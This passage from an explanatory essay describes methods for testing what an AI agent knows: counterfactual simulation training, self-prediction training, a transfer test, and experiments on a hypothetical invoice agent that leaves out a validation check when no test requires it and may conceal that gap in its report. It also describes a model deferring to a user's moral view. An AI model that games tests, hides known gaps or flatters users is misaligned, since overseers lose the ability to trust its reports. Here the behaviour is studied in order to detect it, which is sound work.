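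The claim that the invoice agent knew about the missing check similarly implies that it would have acted differently if the check had been there. This difference may not appear in its report, because the agent would report that the function is complete whether it was hiding a gap or had nothing to hide. The developer has to look for other behaviour that depends on whether the check is missing.

### Training models to predict their own changes

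Untrained models are often poor at predicting how changed instructions would affect them, so researchers have tried to train the ability.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to reveal in their reasoning what influenced their answers. They add a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them, and record the model's answer with and without the cue. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the second model predicts correctly, with at most ten attempts. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading original less likely. The first model may follow the cue, as long as its reasoning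 shows whether it did.

In one test, a user said she had eaten a donut that her husband was saving and that she did not think this was wrong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and presented that view as its own moral judgement. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

On a set of logic questions, the second model went from detecting 12% of the answers that a cue had changed to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. When the researchers replaced the cues with varied changes to the question, such as asking about a different object, predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On two of the four sets of questions, this improvement came from more consistent answers, not more informative reasoning. Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer. A score that combines detections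 and false alarms rose from 53 to 57 for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer. The models may have learned mainly to acknowledge familiar kinds of influence, so a developer cannot assume that a model trained to admit deferring to a professor will also admit that it skipped a check because no test required it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained on a much wider range of changes. They trained models to answer yes or no to claims about how edits would change their own responses, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. On new claims, both models then predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. They also improved on planted cues, which had not been part of their training. However, when a user's opinion had changed the larger model's verdict on a moral question, the model acknowledged this in only 11% of cases,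 up from none before training.

A model could make such predictions by drawing on its own internal state or by learning from the examples how a model like it behaves. To find out which, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on the same number of claims about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models therefore seem to learn from the examples, and the invoice agent's predictions about itself would deserve no more weight than another model's. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but on simpler classification tasks, so the two results may not conflict.

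Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

### The transfer test

An investigator can also test an account by giving the inferred knowledge to someone who lacks it. If the account is right and complete, the recipient should come to perform like the agent that has the knowledge:

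share of gap closed = (score with the information − score without it) / (score of the one who knows − score without it).

Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison with agents doing office tasks, but they had written the knowledge themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge that had to be inferred, though their experts were human. They used 700 real conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o read 320 of these and listed the steps that experts seemed to follow. For the experts' own account, they used a three-step framework that earlier researchers had condensed from interviews with four expert tutors.

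Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each one kind of guidance or none, and had them reply to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the 456 novices in the final sample scored below the experts.

| Guidance for the novices | Gap to the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
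| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| GPT-4o's list, written without the conversations | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| GPT-4o's list from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| GPT-4o's list from the conversations, no limit | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

The experts' own account closed about half the gap, and the unrestricted list drawn from their behaviour closed all of it. The intervals are wide, but the difference between the two kinds of guidance (0.52 points) is unlikely to be due to chance.

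Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. However, the experiment is better evidence that the list was useful than that it described what the experts knew. The list's advantage over the experts' account was in caring, and it told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of replies from novices given this list opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% from those given a list GPT-4o had written without the conversations. This advice could raise the caring score whether or not it captures anything experts do.

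A second experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, adds to this doubt. Its replies scored about as well overall with general teaching tips from two university websites as with the list inferred from the experts, although the list made them more useful. GPT-4o also outscored the experts when it used the list, so the scores must have depended on something besides the experts' knowledge.

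For an agent, the investigator can compare actions instead of scores, since a recipient with the right information should make the same choices as the original agent, including the same mistakes. In an invented example, the invoice agent leaves out the check in 24 of 30 runs when it can read the visible tests and in 6 of 30 when it cannot. The developer suspects that the agent leaves out the check because it knows that no test uses a negative quantity. When the developer tells this fact to copies that cannot read the tests, they leave out the check in 21 of 30 runs, which closes (21 − 6)/(24 − 6), or 83%, of the gap. When the developer instead tells other copies that no test invoice has more than ten lines, they leave out the check in only 7 of 30 runs, so merely mentioning the tests does not cause the effect.

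This would show that the fact is enough to produce most of the behaviour. The original agent might still have left out the check for another reason, for example because it treated the test invoices as covering every kind of real invoice.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Different claims about an agent's knowledge require different evidence. In the table, p stands for the information in question. For the invoice agent, p is the fact that its code lacks the check.

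| Claim | Evidence it requires | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on p | Changing p and nothing else changes the behaviour as predicted, over many runs and by more than a neutral edit does | It hands its code to a reviewer more often when the check is missing than when it is there |
| The agent can use p in new situations | Predictions fixed in advance come true in several different tasks where p matters | It guards against negative quantities when it writes other code that relies on the function |
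| The agent represents p internally | An activation probe reads p during the run, and removing that pattern changes the behaviour more than removing a random one | It submits its code more often once the pattern is gone |
| The agent knew p and withheld it | Its behaviour depended on p before it reported, it can state p, and whether it does so depends on a reason to conceal it | It acts on the gap, leaves it out of the report, and admits it when an admission costs nothing |

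The developer can test the first claim with the earlier offer to submit the code for points or hand it to a reviewer. The developer puts the offer in the original instructions so that it doesn't prompt the agent to reread its code at the end. The developer saves a run at the point where the code is finished and continues it many times. In half of the continuations, the developer first adds the missing check to the code and to the agent's record of writing it. Suppose the agent hands the code to the reviewer in 19 of 30 continuations without the check and 7 of 30 with it. The difference is 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the agent's choice very probably depends on whether the check is missing.

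To check the second claim, the developer can ask the agent to write a program that loads old invoices, some of which contain typing errors, and passes them to the function. If the agent can use its knowledge of the gap, it should screen out negative quantities in the new program, and should do so less often when the function already refuses them. Checking the third claim requires access to the model's activations, which most developers do not have for commercial models.

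The fourth claim is the most serious accusation and the easiest to make too early. Suppose the developer asks the agent to list any known gaps in its report, using two versions of the instructions. In one version the agent loses a point for each gap it admits, and in the other there is no penalty. The agent mentions the missing check in 4 of 30 runs with the penalty and in 25 of 30 without it. Both versions include the request to list gaps, so the request alone does not explain the difference. But perhaps the agent only looks for gaps when there is no penalty for admitting them.

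Suppose the agent handed over its code in 18 of the 26 runs in which it kept silent, but in only 7 of 30 runs with the same version of the instructions when its code had the check. At that rate, an agent that had not noticed the gap would have handed over its code in about 6 of the 26 silent runs. The developer could then reasonably conclude that in roughly 12 of the silent runs the agent knew about the gap and did not mention it.

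The developer still could not say which 12. The experiment also would not settle what happened in the original run, where the instructions mentioned neither points nor a penalty for admitting gaps. It would make concealment in that run more plausible, but for direct evidence the developer would need the agent's reasoning or activations from that run.
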